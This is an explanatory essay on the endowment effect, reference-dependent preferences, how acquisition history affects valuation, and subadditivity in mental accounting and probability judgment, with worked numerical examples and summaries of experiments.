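In most experiments on the endowment effect, people probably expect to keep what they have, so the results can't show whether they compare outcomes with their possessions or with their expectations. Kőszegi and Rabin assume that people compare outcomes with their expectations, defined as the beliefs they held between first focusing on a decision and shortly before its outcome. An employee who expected a $60,000 salary and gets $50,000 will see a loss, even if she is richer than before. Someone who misses a concert she expected to attend feels worse than someone who never planned to go, although neither lost anything she owned.

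Since people usually expect several possible outcomes, the reference point becomes a probability distribution G. An outcome drawn from a distribution F then has the utility

U(F|G) = the average of u(c|r), with c drawn from F and r drawn independently from G.

For example, if someone expected an even chance of $0 or $100, getting $50 feels partly like a gain of $50 and partly like a loss of $50.

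With G fixed, U(F|G) is still an average over outcomes, as expected utility requires. But if a person knows about a gamble long enough to expect it, choosing F also changes G. We can then compare gambles by U(F|F), but these comparisons violate the independence axiom.

Suppose again that η = 1 and λ = 2, and that a gamble pays one of two amounts d dollars apart, with probabilities q and 1 − q. The person compares the higher amount with the lower one with probability q(1 − q), which adds d, and the lower with the higher with the same probability, which subtracts 2d. The gamble is therefore worth its average payoff minus q(1 − q)d.

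She values an even chance of $5 or nothing at 2.50 − 1.25 = 1.25, so she is indifferent between it and a sure $1.25. By independence, she should remain indifferent if we replace each option with a coin toss between that option and $5. But she values an even chance of $1.25 or $5 at 3.125 − 0.9375, or about 2.19, and prefers the other mixture, a three-quarters chance of $5, which she values at 3.75 − 0.9375, or about 2.81. No utility function over amounts of money has expected values that represent both judgments.

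Kőszegi and Rabin's shopping example shows the same dependence, with the mug in place of their pair of shoes. A shopper thinks there is a probability q that the mug will be free, and that it will otherwise be too expensive to buy. She then finds it on sale at a price she hadn't expected. She will pay up to 5(2 + q)/3 dollars, which is $3.33 if she was sure she wouldn't get it, $4.17 if she thought the chance was one half, and $5 if she was sure she would. Kőszegi and Rabin call this the attachment effect, because the more she expected to have the mug, the more going without it feels like a loss.

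The price she expected also matters. If she was sure she would buy the mug for $3, she will pay up to $6. If she was sure she would get it free, she will pay only up to $5, because the whole price then feels like an unexpected loss. Because of this comparison effect, lowering the price people expect can make them less willing to buy at a higher price.

As a result, a standard way of measuring value no longer measures anything fixed. Experimenters often ask people whether they would trade at each of a series of prices, then draw one price at random and carry out whatever they agreed to at that price. Someone with ordinary preferences does best by answering honestly, whatever prices are likely. In Kőszegi and Rabin's model, the answers depend on which prices are likely. Ariely and colleagues describe an experiment that supports this. People would pay $8.47 on average for a mug when an extra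 share of the possible prices was at $25, but only $3.33 when the extra share was at 10 cents. The result fits the comparison effect better than the attachment effect, since a good chance of getting a nearly free mug should have made people more attached to it.

### Plans that fulfil themselves

To explain where expectations come from, Kőszegi and Rabin assume that a person predicts her own behaviour correctly. She can therefore expect to follow a plan only if she would want to carry it out once she expected to. They call such a plan a personal equilibrium.

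More than one expectation can be self-fulfilling. At a price of $6, a person who expects to buy the mug will buy it, because not buying would mean losing a mug, while a person who expects not to buy it will leave it, because buying would mean losing $6. The same holds for any price between $3.33 and $7.50.

If prices are certain and she can choose which plan to expect, she picks the plan with the highest consumption utility. She then buys whenever the price is below $5 and sells whenever it is above, as she would if she felt no loss aversion. Under these conditions, her choices fit a single utility of possessions, m.

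If someone else shapes her expectations, she loses the protection from money pumps. A trader who gets her used to the idea of buying the mug for $7 can sell it to her at that price. If he later gets her used to the idea of giving it up for $4, he can buy it back, since keeping it would now feel like losing $4. She would again have no mug, and $3 less than when she started. Kőszegi and Rabin mention a milder version, in which some car dealers promise a very low price and raise it once the customer expects to drive the car home. In the model this can backfire, because the new price looks worse beside the old one.

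A person can also do worse under the only plan she can expect to follow than if she were unable to buy. Suppose the mug will be free or cost $2.50, with equal chances. She will certainly take it if it is free, so she comes to expect it, and then she also buys it at $2.50. With η = 1, this plan is worth 3.75 − 0.625(λ − 1), which is negative if λ is more than 7. A plan never to take a mug would be worth 0, but she can't expect to stick to it when the mug is free.

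*Reference-Dependent Consumption Plans*, a 2008 draft by Kőszegi and Rabin, extends the model so that changes in beliefs themselves bring utility, even before anything happens. The way news arrives therefore matters. Suppose a person has an even chance of winning a mug worth 5, a loss again counts double, and news matters as much in advance as at the time. If she learns the result all at once, her average gain–loss utility is −1.25. If she first learns that her chance has risen to three quarters or fallen to one quarter, and only later learns the result, the average is about −1.56, because the extra step exposes her to bad news that may turn out not to matter.

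A single utility function could represent this person only if the outcome included what she originally expected, what she believed at each stage, and what she got.

### Preferences that no choice reveals

Even if we know someone's reference point, we may be unable to observe some of their preferences. Suppose a mug owner would rather keep her mug than trade it for either $4 or a chocolate bar. As long as she can keep the mug, she will, so her choices won't show whether she prefers the money or the chocolate as an owner.

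Bleichrodt argues that preferences must be incomplete if the reference point is always one of the options. His example is a patient whose current treatment will give him 10 more years of life if he has disease A and 15 if he has disease B. One new treatment would give him 8 and 12 years respectively, and another would give him 10 and 9. The current treatment is at least as good as either alternative for both diseases and better for at least one, so he keeps it, and we can't learn from his choices how he ranks the other two.

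Taking the current treatment away and asking the patient to choose again could change his reference point. Bleichrodt cites studies in which people compared a guaranteed state of health with a risky treatment and took the guaranteed state as their reference point. If the patient similarly took one of the new treatments as his reference point, we would learn how he ranks the new treatments from there rather than from his current treatment.

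The argument depends on the view, common in economics, that preferences are whatever choices reveal. The patient may still have a clear opinion about the two new treatments. If both diseases are equally likely and he cares only about his average remaining years, he would favor the first, which gives him 10, over the second, which gives him 9.5. Bleichrodt acknowledges that some authors accept psychological preferences of this kind, but he doesn't follow them.

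He also shows that even without them, under suitable conditions, each reference point r has its own function U(c, r), and the person maximises its expected value whenever at least one of two options is as good as r. Preferences are missing only between options that are both worse than r. This gap doesn't affect predictions of what the patient will do, because he never chooses an option below his reference point while the reference point is available. But anyone who wants to use his utilities to judge how bad a forced change would be needs the missing comparisons.

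### Procedures and experience

This theory would matter less if the price gap came from how experimenters ask for prices. Kahneman and colleagues tried to rule this out by having the same people trade tokens first. To give people a reason to trade, the experimenters varied how much cash they would pay each person for a token. Since they handed out tokens and goods at random, about half should have changed hands if ownership made no difference. Over four experiments, people made 91 percent of the expected trades in tokens, but only 31 percent of the expected trades in mugs, pens and other goods. In the first experiment, the median seller wanted $5.25 for a mug in all four rounds, while the median buyer never offered more than $2.75, so practice didn't close the gap.

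Plott and Zeiler (2005), in *The willingness to pay-willingness to accept gap*, still suspected that people misunderstood the procedure. When they ran an experiment designed to remove such misconceptions, the gap for mugs disappeared. They later wrote that the gap can be "turned on and off" by such procedures.

Isoni, Loomes and Sugden (2011) pointed out that Plott and Zeiler's study had also collected prices for lotteries, which their paper left out, and that these prices showed a significant and persistent gap. New experiments by Isoni and colleagues confirmed that there was a gap for lotteries but not for mugs. Plott and Zeiler (2011) replied that all the mug data count against the endowment effect and that the lottery gaps are associated with unstable attitudes to uncertainty. Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015), in *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap*, failed to replicate the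 original result.

Kahneman and colleagues describe an experiment by Knetsch that involved no prices, so misunderstood prices can't explain its results. Knetsch gave one class of students mugs and offered to swap them for chocolate bars, gave another class chocolate bars and offered the reverse swap, and let a third class choose. In the first class, 89 percent went home with a mug, compared with 10 percent in the second and 56 percent in the third. This is strong evidence that what people start with affects what they end up with, at least among students with no other reason to trade.

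Kőszegi and Rabin cite a 2003 field experiment by List, who found the endowment effect among inexperienced sports card collectors but a much smaller and statistically insignificant effect among experienced ones. They suggest that experienced traders expect to part with what they have just acquired, so selling it doesn't feel like a loss. They interpret Plott and Zeiler's result in the same way, as a case where the procedure broke the link between owning something and expecting to keep it.

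That interpretation lets one theory cover both students and traders, but it has been hard to confirm directly. When experimenters told people that they might have to exchange what they had, the owners' attachment should have weakened, but sellers still valued the goods more than buyers did.

### Is it loss aversion?

Other critics accept that owners ask for more but doubt that loss aversion is the reason. The marketing researchers David Gal and Derek Rucker argued in 2018 that researchers apply loss aversion to everyday situations where it doesn't belong. Gal's alternative explanation, according to Wikipedia's *Endowment effect*, is inertia. If people have no precise value for a mug, there is a range of prices at which neither buyers nor sellers see much reason to trade. A seller who asks for $7 and a buyer who offers $3 might then have the same vague idea of what a mug is worth.

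Inertia can explain Knetsch's swaps if most students were nearly indifferent between mugs and chocolate. The near-even split in the third class is consistent with this, but it would also arise if half the students strongly preferred mugs and half strongly preferred chocolate. The choosers' valuations in the mug experiments are harder to explain by inertia. The choosers had no mug to hold on to, so nothing obvious should have pushed their valuations to either end of the vague range. Yet in the group of 77, they valued the mug at $3.12, almost as low as the buyers did.

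Evidence from gambles is mixed too. Lejarraga and Hertwig report that a 2013 review by Yechiam and Hochman found loss-averse choices in only four of 24 studies that offered equal chances of winning or losing the same amount. They also report that Walasek and Stewart found loss aversion when possible gains went up to $40 and possible losses to $20, but not when gains and losses covered the same range. If this is right, what looks like a stable λ depends partly on the gambles a person has seen.

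Mrkva, Johnson and colleagues (2019) defended loss aversion against Gal's claim that it is a "fallacy", using experiments with small stakes of at most €6 in one study and $20 in another. They chose small amounts because several researchers had argued that loss aversion shrinks or reverses when little is at stake. They accept that its strength varies and ask what it varies with.

Loss aversion may reverse direction as well as vary in strength. Mellers and colleagues (2021) found that pain exceeded pleasure when people's reference point was positive, and the reverse when it was negative. People also differ from one another. *Heterogeneity of Gain-Loss Attitudes* cites a review of eight studies in which an average of 22 percent of participants gave more weight to gains than to losses.

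Such people could be exploited if they valued mugs the same way. With η = 1 and λ = 1/2, a person in the model would pay up to $6.67 for the $5 mug and, once she owned it, sell it for anything above $3.75. A trader could sell her the mug for $6, buy it back for $4 and repeat, gaining $2 each time. However, seven of the eight studies measured attitudes mostly through choices between lotteries, and a person who likes gambling doesn't necessarily value mugs in this way.

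A third explanation is that owning a thing makes people like it more, whether or not they are thinking of parting with it. Shu tested this with 90 students in *Is the Endowment Effect Due to Loss Aversion or Mere Ownership?* On average, buyers would pay $2.47 for a mug and sellers wanted $4.26. A third group got a mug and then said what they would pay for a second one. A second mug can only be a gain, so loss aversion would not lead them to offer more than other buyers. They offered $4.52, about the same as the sellers' price.

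Shu also tested whether mugs are worth more as a pair by asking a fourth group, who had no mugs, what they would pay for two. They offered $2.22 per mug, slightly less than the buyers of one. She concludes that ownership alone can explain the gap, though the exact prices are uncertain because each group had so few students.

Shu's result is harder to fit into a single utility than loss aversion is. A utility that depends on the number of mugs a person owns could make the second mug worth more than the first, but then two mugs bought together should be worth the sum of those two values. Her averages are $4.44 for a pair bought together and $2.47 + $4.52 = $6.99 for one mug and then another. If buying the first mug has the same effect on people as receiving it free, the value of having two mugs depends on whether the person got them one at a time or together.

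## How the way an object was acquired changes its value

Loss aversion and mere ownership both concern the difference between owners and non-owners, but owners of identical objects may also value them differently depending on how they got them. Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1994), in *Source dependence in the valuation of objects*, tested this in two experiments. In one, people who believed they had earned a prize through their performance on a classroom exercise valued it more than people who believed they had got it by chance. In the other, people who got the prize for doing a task well valued it more than people who got it for doing the task badly. In both experiments, the difference was about as large as the endowment effect.

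Everyone in these comparisons had the prize. If the reference point is what a person owns, a function of possessions and reference point gives all of them the same selling price, so adding the reference point to the description of the outcome doesn't explain why their prices differed.

### Earning, winning and making

In *What factors affect the valuation of reward objects?*, Rowe, Petersen and Andersen tried to repeat the result with 94 accounting students. The students took a 15-question vocabulary quiz, learned their scores, and then received a mug regardless of score. They wanted an average of $6.55 for it, and their prices were about 48 cents higher for each additional correct answer. An award ceremony with applause, flash photographs and Queen's "We Are the Champions" added about $2.50. Students who attributed their scores to skill rather than luck didn't ask for significantly more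 than others with the same score.

This is weaker evidence than the original experiments. The scores were not assigned at random, and the mugs had "Outstanding Accounting Student" written on them, which is more flattering to someone who has just done well. The pricing rule also encouraged students to ask for somewhat more than their mugs were worth to them, because they received the price they named as long as it was no higher than a figure hidden in an envelope.

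In *The Trophy Effect*, Bühren and Pleßner (2014) separated the effect of winning from the effect of working. In each version of their experiment, half the participants got a pen that everyone knew cost €2.10 in a nearby shop. The results below come from a blog's outline of the paper, *Bühren and Pleßner (2014) on “The Trophy Effect”* (2017).

| Version | Who got a pen | Prices |
| --- | --- | --- |
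| Baseline | Half the group, with no task | Sellers asked about twice what buyers offered |
| Lottery | Winners of a lottery that everyone knew about | Much the same as the baseline |
| Work | People chosen at random, who first had to take a 15-minute maths quiz | Sellers asked for more than in the baseline |
| Trophy | People who scored above the median in the quiz | Sellers asked for €4.40, and buyers' offers fell from €1 to €0.50 |

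Bühren and Pleßner describe the last result as a complete market failure, because the winners asked so much and the losers offered so little. Luck alone had little effect, but work alone had a large one, even though the quiz results in that version made no difference to who got a pen. Doing badly on the quiz apparently made people want the pen less. Missing out on a pen didn't, since people who had lost the lottery offered as much as baseline buyers.

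People can also earn an object by making it. Norton, Mochon and Ariely coined the term "IKEA effect" in 2012 for the extra value people place on products they have made or assembled themselves. Bühren and Pleßner, in *IKEA Effect vs. Trophy Effect*, compared it with the effect of winning. Winning a paper plane raised its value more than folding one did. With 3-D puzzles, which were more expensive, they found instead that losers valued the puzzle less. They attribute the plane result to the winners' positive emotions and the puzzle result to the losers' negative ones.

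### How long a person has owned a thing

*The Effect of Ownership History on the Valuation of Objects* (Strahilevitz and Loewenstein, 1998) reports four studies of how current and past ownership affect the value people place on an object. People valued an object more the longer they had owned it. In one comparison, people who had had a mug for 20 minutes wanted more for it than people who had just received one. People who had owned an object and lost it valued it more than people who had never had it, and the increase seemed to depend on how long they had owned it before the loss.

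The behavior of former owners is hard to explain with any utility that depends only on what a person has. They will pay more for a mug than people who never owned one, even though neither group has a mug.

A reference point that moves slowly could explain both findings. Let q be how used a person is to having the mug, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely), and treat it like the probability of having the mug in Kőszegi and Rabin's model. With the numbers used before (a mug worth 5, gains counting double and losses triple), having the mug rather than not having it is worth 10 + 5q. Money gained counts double, so an owner wants at least (10 + 5q)/2 dollars to sell, which rises from $5.00 to $7.50 as she gets used to the mug. Money spent counts triple, so a former owner will pay at most (10 + 5q)/3 dollars to get it back, which is $3.33 if she has forgotten the mug and $4.17 if she is still half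 used to it.

On this account, a single number summarizes the whole history of ownership, which keeps the utility function simple. But Strahilevitz and Loewenstein also found that people saw an object as more attractive the longer they had it, though not as soon as they got it. Getting used to having a mug shouldn't make it look better, so some of the increase in its value may be in the 5, the mug's value without any comparison.

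### Earned and unearned money

Money is a useful test of source dependence because banknotes of the same value are interchangeable. Psychologists argue that people still sort money by its origin. In *Does AI-assisted labor change how earnings are spent?*, Zong and Lyu (2026) review research in which people spent windfalls more readily on pleasures and took more risks with them than with earned income. They say the evidence that origin matters is most reliable for sharing money with others.

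Whether people earned something or were given it can make little difference to how much of it they share. In a pilot study, *How selfish is a thirsty man?*, participants offered others 33 percent of money they had earned and 41 percent of money they had received. For water, they offered 54 percent when they had earned it and 57 percent when they had received it. The statistical analysis found that offers were similar in both cases.

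Zong and Lyu's own experiment varied how much work people did for the same pay. They had 179 people in China produce three advertising headlines. Some wrote the headlines themselves, some chose and edited suggestions from an AI system, and some pressed a button and submitted whatever the system produced. Each earned 10 yuan and decided how much of it to stake on a gamble that was equally likely to return two and a half times the stake or nothing.

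The more the system did, the less people felt they had earned the money. But they didn't stake significantly more of it, and they weren't significantly more inclined to choose a pleasurable purchase over a practical one. The study was too small to rule out modest effects. The participants also knew in advance that they would get the 10 yuan however good their headlines were, which may have made the money feel less earned in every group. Still, the study shows that people's feelings about where a thing came from can change considerably without a detectable change in what they do with it.

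If money had to be labeled by how it was acquired, every price stated in money would need the same label. "The mug is worth $7" would be incomplete without saying whether the seven dollars were earned or found.

### Success, effort, ownership or a good deal

Loewenstein and Issacharoff suggest that people value a prize by what they associate with it, so a prize for doing well carries some of the pleasure of having done well. Their second experiment supports this explanation over one based on effort alone, since people who do a task badly may have tried just as hard. The low offers from Bühren and Pleßner's quiz losers also fit, because the pen reminded them of failure. But association with success can't be the full explanation, since people who took the quiz only as work also asked for more.

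Another possibility is that effort and contact make a thing feel more like one's own. In *Possession, feelings of ownership and the endowment effect*, Reb and Connolly (2007) tested the effect of having an object separately from that of owning it. In their first experiment, with 99 students in Singapore, some students kept a chocolate bar on their desks for about half an hour during an unrelated task and were told not to eat it. Others only saw a bar afterwards. The experimenters then told some students from each group that they owned a bar and could exchange it for money. They offered the rest a choice between a bar and money.

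Students who'd had the bar on their desks valued it at 1.72 Singapore dollars on average, compared with 1.35 for those who hadn't. Legal ownership made a smaller difference (1.60 against 1.47), which could easily be due to chance. A second experiment, with 96 students and coffee mugs, showed the same pattern (3.84 against 3.00 for possession, 3.58 against 3.30 for ownership), although the students had the mugs for only a minute or two.

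In both experiments, the students who had held the object felt more strongly that it was theirs, and this feeling statistically accounted for the higher prices. It is less certain that the feeling caused those prices. In the chocolate experiment, students rated their feelings after giving their valuations, and someone who has just put a high price on a thing may conclude that she is attached to it.

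In *A Reference Price Theory of the Endowment Effect*, Weaver and Frederick propose that the price gap is caused by people's dislike of trading on bad terms, rather than by ownership itself. People judge the terms by a reference price, usually what the thing costs in a shop. The blog Data Colada gives the example of someone who values a mug at $1, whether or not she owns it, but thinks the usual price is $3. She will pay at most $1 for the mug, but if she already owns it, she holds out for $3 because she would feel foolish selling it for less.

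To test this, Weaver and Frederick varied the reference price for the same object. They told some of their 125 participants that a cinema sold a box of sweets for $4.00, and others that a discount store sold it for $1.49, both of which were true. With the cinema price, owners wanted $2.88 on average and non-owners offered $1.54. With the store price, the figures were $1.58 and $1.20, a difference that might be due to chance. In another experiment, 133 people could swap highlighter pens for cable straps or the reverse. Most kept what they had when the packages showed their real prices, but 49 percent swapped when the price stickers showed about a dollar. This matters because the results of Knetsch's experiments on swapping mugs and chocolate had seemed impossible to explain with a theory about prices.

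Achtypi, Ashby and colleagues asked whether owning a thing changes what people believe about it in *The Endowment Effect and Beliefs About the Market* (2020). In their first experiment, the median owner of a university water bottle wanted £4 for it and the median buyer offered £1, but the two groups gave similar estimates of what water bottles cost. In a later experiment, owners and non-owners also agreed about the product's quality. Owners asked for roughly what they thought an object of that quality should cost, and buyers offered much less.

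If these explanations are right, a single value for the mug and a dislike of bad deals are enough to account for the owner's two prices. But the explanations don't account for source dependence, because a mug someone earned and a mug she was simply given cost the same in the shop. They also don't explain the prices of the won pens. In Weaver and Frederick's model, a seller's price lies between her own valuation and the reference price. Bühren and Pleßner's winners asked for more than twice the shop price, so the model implies that the pen itself was worth more than €2.10 to them.

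The mugs that people had for 20 minutes are also a problem for the theory, since nothing suggests that the shop price rose in that time. Weaver and Frederick accept that the result fits better with the pain of losing a possession, and offer their theory as a supplement to that usual explanation. This seems right, because the wish for a good deal explains much of the gap between owners and non-owners but not the differences among owners, which probably come from feelings about the object and the occasion on which they got it.

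### The earned mug and the handed mug

Suppose a student wants at least $9 for a mug she earned in a quiz and at least $6 for an identical mug that someone gave her. She would sell the second mug for $7 but not the first. If both count as "a mug", she ranks a mug both above and below $7, and no utility function can represent that. If "a mug I earned" and "a mug I was given" are separate outcomes, a utility function can represent her choices by assigning them 9 and 6, with each dollar worth 1.

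The split accounts only for how an object was acquired. Before anyone gave her a mug, she might have paid no more than $3 for one, and explaining that still requires a reference point or a dislike of bad deals.

This consistency means that the two mugs are no longer interchangeable. Someone who regards all such mugs as the same would swap hers for another plus ten cents, but the student won't swap the earned mug for the handed one unless she also gets $3. The shop price doesn't limit what she asks, either. If a shop sold the same mug for $5, an ordinary owner could accept any offer above $5, buy a replacement and keep the difference. Similarly, one of Bühren and Pleßner's winners could have sold the pen for €3, bought a new one and kept 90 cents, but someone who wants €4.40 turns that offer down.

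Nobody can buy "a mug I earned", because once the student sells hers, the buyer has a mug he bought. She gives up a different outcome from the one he receives, even though the mug is the same, so an observer can learn little from the price about how much people value mugs they earned.

The loop test also becomes weaker, because there are fewer loops in which her prices could fail it. If she sells the earned mug for $9 and buys another for $5, then under the old description she is back where she started with $4 more. Under the new one, she has exchanged an earned mug for a bought one, and she can't undo that without getting back the same mug she sold.

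If earning a thing added a fixed premium to its value, the price of one mug could still help predict the price of the other. Ten kinds of goods with five origins would then require ten values and five premiums, or 15 numbers, instead of 50 separate prices. The experiments make a fixed premium seem unlikely. Winning raised the value of a paper plane, but for the 3-D puzzle the effect came from the losers. The premium also changes with time. When Bühren and Pleßner had people wait two hours or a week before naming their prices, the effect of winning disappeared and only the usual gap between buyers and sellers remained. "A pen I won just now" would therefore describe the good more precisely than "a pen I won."

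People also underestimate how much they will value an object once they receive it. Loewenstein and Adler (1995), in *A Bias in the Prediction of Tastes*, found this in two experiments. It also happened in the work version of the pen experiment, where people expected to want less than €2 for the pen but wanted more than €3.50 after the quiz.

Suppose a participant must choose before the quiz whether to end up with the pen or €2.50. Based on her forecast, she takes the money, but when asked again after the quiz, she takes the pen. Both times she is choosing between an earned pen and an earned €2.50, so adding "earned" to the description doesn't reconcile the two choices. A single utility can still represent her preferences if her first choice rested on a false belief about her own tastes, which is how Loewenstein and Adler interpret such forecasts. Otherwise, the description of the outcome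 would have to include when she chose.

### Gifts, heirlooms and stolen goods

For some objects, treating physically identical items with different histories as different outcomes seems to describe what people care about. A widow who learns that a jeweller has replaced her wedding ring with a perfect copy has lost something, even if she would never have noticed the swap. Someone who finds out that her second-hand bicycle was stolen may no longer want it, even if the police will never trace it. The widow's unwillingness to substitute the copy for the ring is part of her preferences, so a utility function that treated the two as the same outcome would wrongly predict that she would accept the copy and ten dollars in exchange for the ring.

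Where money comes from may matter in a similar way. Zong and Lyu mention research suggesting that people prefer to spend money with bad associations on useful things rather than pleasures, as though doing so made the money cleaner.

A high asking price for such an object may not measure how much its owner values it, though. Weaver and Frederick suggest that when people ask for enormous sums to give up environmental goods, many of them are protesting against a transaction they find offensive. Someone who asks a million dollars for her grandmother's watch may likewise object to selling it at all. If a thief took the watch, she might not pay anything like a million to get it back. Her objection would then be to the act of selling, and it would be a mistake to count it as part of the value of "a watch I inherited".

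The customs around an exchange can matter as much as the object. *How the Custom Suppresses the Endowment Effect* describes experiments with French participants and Kanak, the indigenous people of New Caledonia. In an ordinary laboratory exchange, both groups were reluctant to swap a pen for a box of Smarties, or the reverse. When the exchange followed Kanak custom, the reluctance disappeared. A general attachment to whatever one has just received can't alone explain this difference.

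The chocolate bar that lay on a student's desk for half an hour is at the other extreme. Having it there raised the price she would sell it for, but hardly anyone would give that as a reason for wanting more money. Adding "lay on my desk" to the description of the outcome would fit her choices without describing anything she cares about.

The pen from the maths quiz is harder to classify. Winners seemed to lower their prices when they began to doubt that the quiz had been marked correctly, which suggests that they cared about having deserved the pen as well as about a pleasant association. Yet the premium disappeared within two hours, even though they had still won. Perhaps they valued the achievement at first, but a 15-minute quiz soon came to seem trivial. Or perhaps a good mood had raised the prices they named.

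## Subadditivity: when the parts are valued at more than the whole

The value a person places on something can depend on whether it comes all at once or in parts. A valuation v is subadditive if v(A and B together) ≤ v(A) + v(B), where v(A) and v(B) are the values of A and B on their own. This inequality can have three different causes: additional goods are worth less, one total is divided into several receipts, or one thing is described in more or less detail.

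### Bundles

Suppose one umbrella is worth $10 to someone who has none, and two are worth $12 to her. Valued separately, the two umbrellas add up to $20, which is more than the pair is worth. This is ordinary diminishing value, and a utility function over holdings can represent it: U(0) = 0, U(1) = 10 and U(2) = 12. Her valuations of gaining and losing umbrellas pass the loop test. The whole can also be worth more than the sum of its parts, as with a pair of shoes, which is worth far more than a left shoe and a right shoe valued separately.

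Whether subadditivity counts against a single utility therefore depends on how someone measured the value of the second part. When she already has the first umbrella, the second is worth $2 to her, and $10 + $2 equals the $12 value of the pair. With a utility of holdings, values measured one after another always add up to the value of the whole, because each is the difference between two totals. People in Shu's mug experiment broke this stricter rule by offering less for two mugs together than the sum of what others offered for a first mug and for a second.

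### One total in several payments

Suppose an agent's reward for receiving x dollars is √x. A single payment of $100 gives it a reward of 10. Two payments of $50 give 7.07 each, for a total of 14.1, and four payments of $25 give a total of 20. In general, n equal payments that sum to $100 give a total of √(100n), which has no upper limit as n grows. An agent that adds up its rewards would therefore want the money split into the smallest possible payments. It would even prefer 25 payments of $1, for a total reward of 25, to one payment of $100.

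Someone could exploit an agent like this. Suppose the agent values a loss of x dollars at −2.25√x, so that losses weigh more than gains, and is offered a package of ten payments of $10 and a single bill for $101. If it values each item separately and adds the results, the payments contribute 31.6 and the bill −22.6, so it accepts the package and ends up $1 poorer. Loss aversion gives some protection when there are only two or three payments, but a trader can always overcome it by splitting the money into more payments.

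The repair is to reward each receipt by the change in √(total), where the total is all the money received so far.

| How $100 arrives | Reward of √(payment) | Reward of the change in √(total) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One payment of $100 | 10 | 10 |
| Two payments of $50 | 7.07 + 7.07 = 14.1 | 7.07 + 2.93 = 10 |
| Four payments of $25 | 5 + 5 + 5 + 5 = 20 | 5 + 2.07 + 1.59 + 1.34 = 10 |

The second $50 now brings less reward than the first, for the same reason that the second umbrella does. To calculate the reward, the agent needs to remember only a running total.

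The unrepaired rewards are sometimes correct. A person who can't save may get more out of $50 in each of two weeks than out of $100 in one week, because she spends each payment on a different week's needs. If the square root of a week's spending measures its value to her, adding the two square roots gives her utility correctly. Adding them would be a mistake if she pooled the money.

### Separated gains and losses

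In *Mental Accounting and Consumer Choice*, Thaler (1985) derived this effect from prospect theory's value function. Two gains are worth more when a person values them separately than when she adds them together first, because the curve flattens as gains grow. He therefore advised against putting all the Christmas presents in one box. By the same reasoning, it is better to combine losses, which he thought was one attraction of credit cards.

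To see whether others agreed, Thaler asked 87 Cornell students to compare pairs of men whose finances had changed by the same amount. In the first pair, one man won $50 in one lottery and $25 in another, while the other won $75 in a single lottery. Fifty-six students thought the man with two wins was happier, 16 chose the man with one, and 15 saw no difference. The repaired square-root agent would also value the two outcomes equally.

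The other three pairs involved losses:

- Two tax authorities wrote to one man, who owed $100 to one and $50 to the other. One authority wrote to the other man, who owed $150. Sixty-six students thought the man with two letters was more upset.
- One man won $100 in a lottery and had to pay $80 for damaging a rug. The other simply won $20, and 61 students thought he was happier.
- One man paid $200 for car repairs and won $25 in a football pool on the same day. The other paid $175 for repairs, and 63 students thought he was more upset.

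The direction of all these answers is compatible with the general shape of prospect theory's curve, but the last answer is hard to reconcile with the values Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992. Under those estimates, winning $25 is worth 17, while reducing a loss from $200 to $175 is worth about 26, so the man with the separate win should have been more upset. Thaler recognised that this case could go either way, since a small separate gain makes up for more when the loss beside it is very large.

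The students also judged how other people would feel rather than making choices themselves. Nobody asked them how much money the man with two wins could give up and still be as happy as the man with one. With the 1992 numbers, a single win would have to be about $82 to match wins of $50 and $25. With the square root, it would have to be $146, which seems absurd. Winning twice may also be more fun than winning once, just as two letters from the tax authorities are more annoying than one. If so, the students were counting pleasant and unpleasant events as well as dollars.

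Thaler suggested that people try to combine or separate outcomes in whichever way makes them happiest. If they could always do so, the effect would disappear for gains, because the man who won $75 could think of it as $50 and another $25. His ability to do this is evidently limited. Thaler also cited his work with Eric Johnson suggesting that people may be unable to merge two losses that reach them separately. Researchers later proposed theories of when people combine events. Kamleitner and Kirchler (2006), in *Personal loan users' mental integration of payment and consumption*, mention Thaler and Johnson's "quasi-hedonic editing" of 1990 and a 1991 model by Linville and Fischer, which mainly concerns events spread over time.

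Smaller units don't always look better. *Money* (2006) reports four experiments in which people saw more value in one large banknote than in the same sum in smaller notes, and were less inclined to spend it. The paper attributes this to the whole being easier to take in than the parts. Taking the square root of each note's value and adding the results would predict the reverse. The two findings are compatible if people treat events, such as wins, as separate gains, but not individual banknotes. But then we can't apply the formula until we know how a person divides what happens to her into separate gains.

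### Unpacking an event

Descriptions can have a similar effect on beliefs. In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events. "Death by accident" and "death by fire, drowning, falling or any other accident" describe the same event, but people judge the more detailed description to be more probable. Tversky and Koehler call adding such detail "unpacking".

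The theory assigns each description a level of support, s, which reflects how strong the evidence for it seems. When a person compares description A with its alternative B, the judged probability of A is s(A)/[s(A) + s(B)]. If "the flight is late" has a support of 1 and "the flight is on time" has a support of 4, the judged probability of a late flight is 1/5, or 20 percent. If unpacking the first description into "late because of the weather, a fault or anything else" raises its support to 1.5, the judged probability rises to 1.5/5.5, or 27 percent. Unpacking the alternative lowers it instead. If the support for "the flight is late" is still 1 and a more detailed description raises the support for an on-time flight to 6, the judged probability of a late flight falls to 1/7, or 14 percent.

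With only two descriptions, the probabilities of A and B always sum to 1, whatever the supports are. Subadditivity appears when someone divides an event further and asks about each part. The probabilities people give for dying by fire, by drowning, by falling and so on sum to more than the probability they give for dying by accident. Tversky and Koehler found the effect was stronger when people judged probabilities than when they judged frequencies.

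These beliefs also change what people will pay. Suppose a traveller values each dollar equally and pays the expected payoff of any bet. She would pay $20 for a ticket that pays $100 if the flight is late, and $27 for one that pays $100 if it is late because of the weather, a fault or anything else. A trader who sells her the second ticket and buys the first from her makes $7 whether or not the flight is late.

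She values $100 the same in both cases but assigns two different probabilities to the same event, so her valuations only look like those of someone who wants money in slices. No utility function for money will remove the discrepancy, because the payoffs are already identical. The probability that multiplies them has to change. One could still fit a utility function by treating $100 from a ticket with a longer description as a better outcome than $100 from a ticket with a shorter one, but that would misrepresent what she wants.

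### Dividing a wait

Time discounting can also be subadditive. People usually value a payment less the longer they have to wait for it, and economists describe this with a discount rate. *Time Discounting* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) describes a 1981 study in which Thaler asked people how much they would want later instead of $15 now. The median answers were $20 in a month, $50 in a year and $100 in ten years, which imply yearly discount rates of 345, 120 and 19 percent. The usual explanation is hyperbolic discounting, meaning that people are more impatient about the near future than about the distant future.

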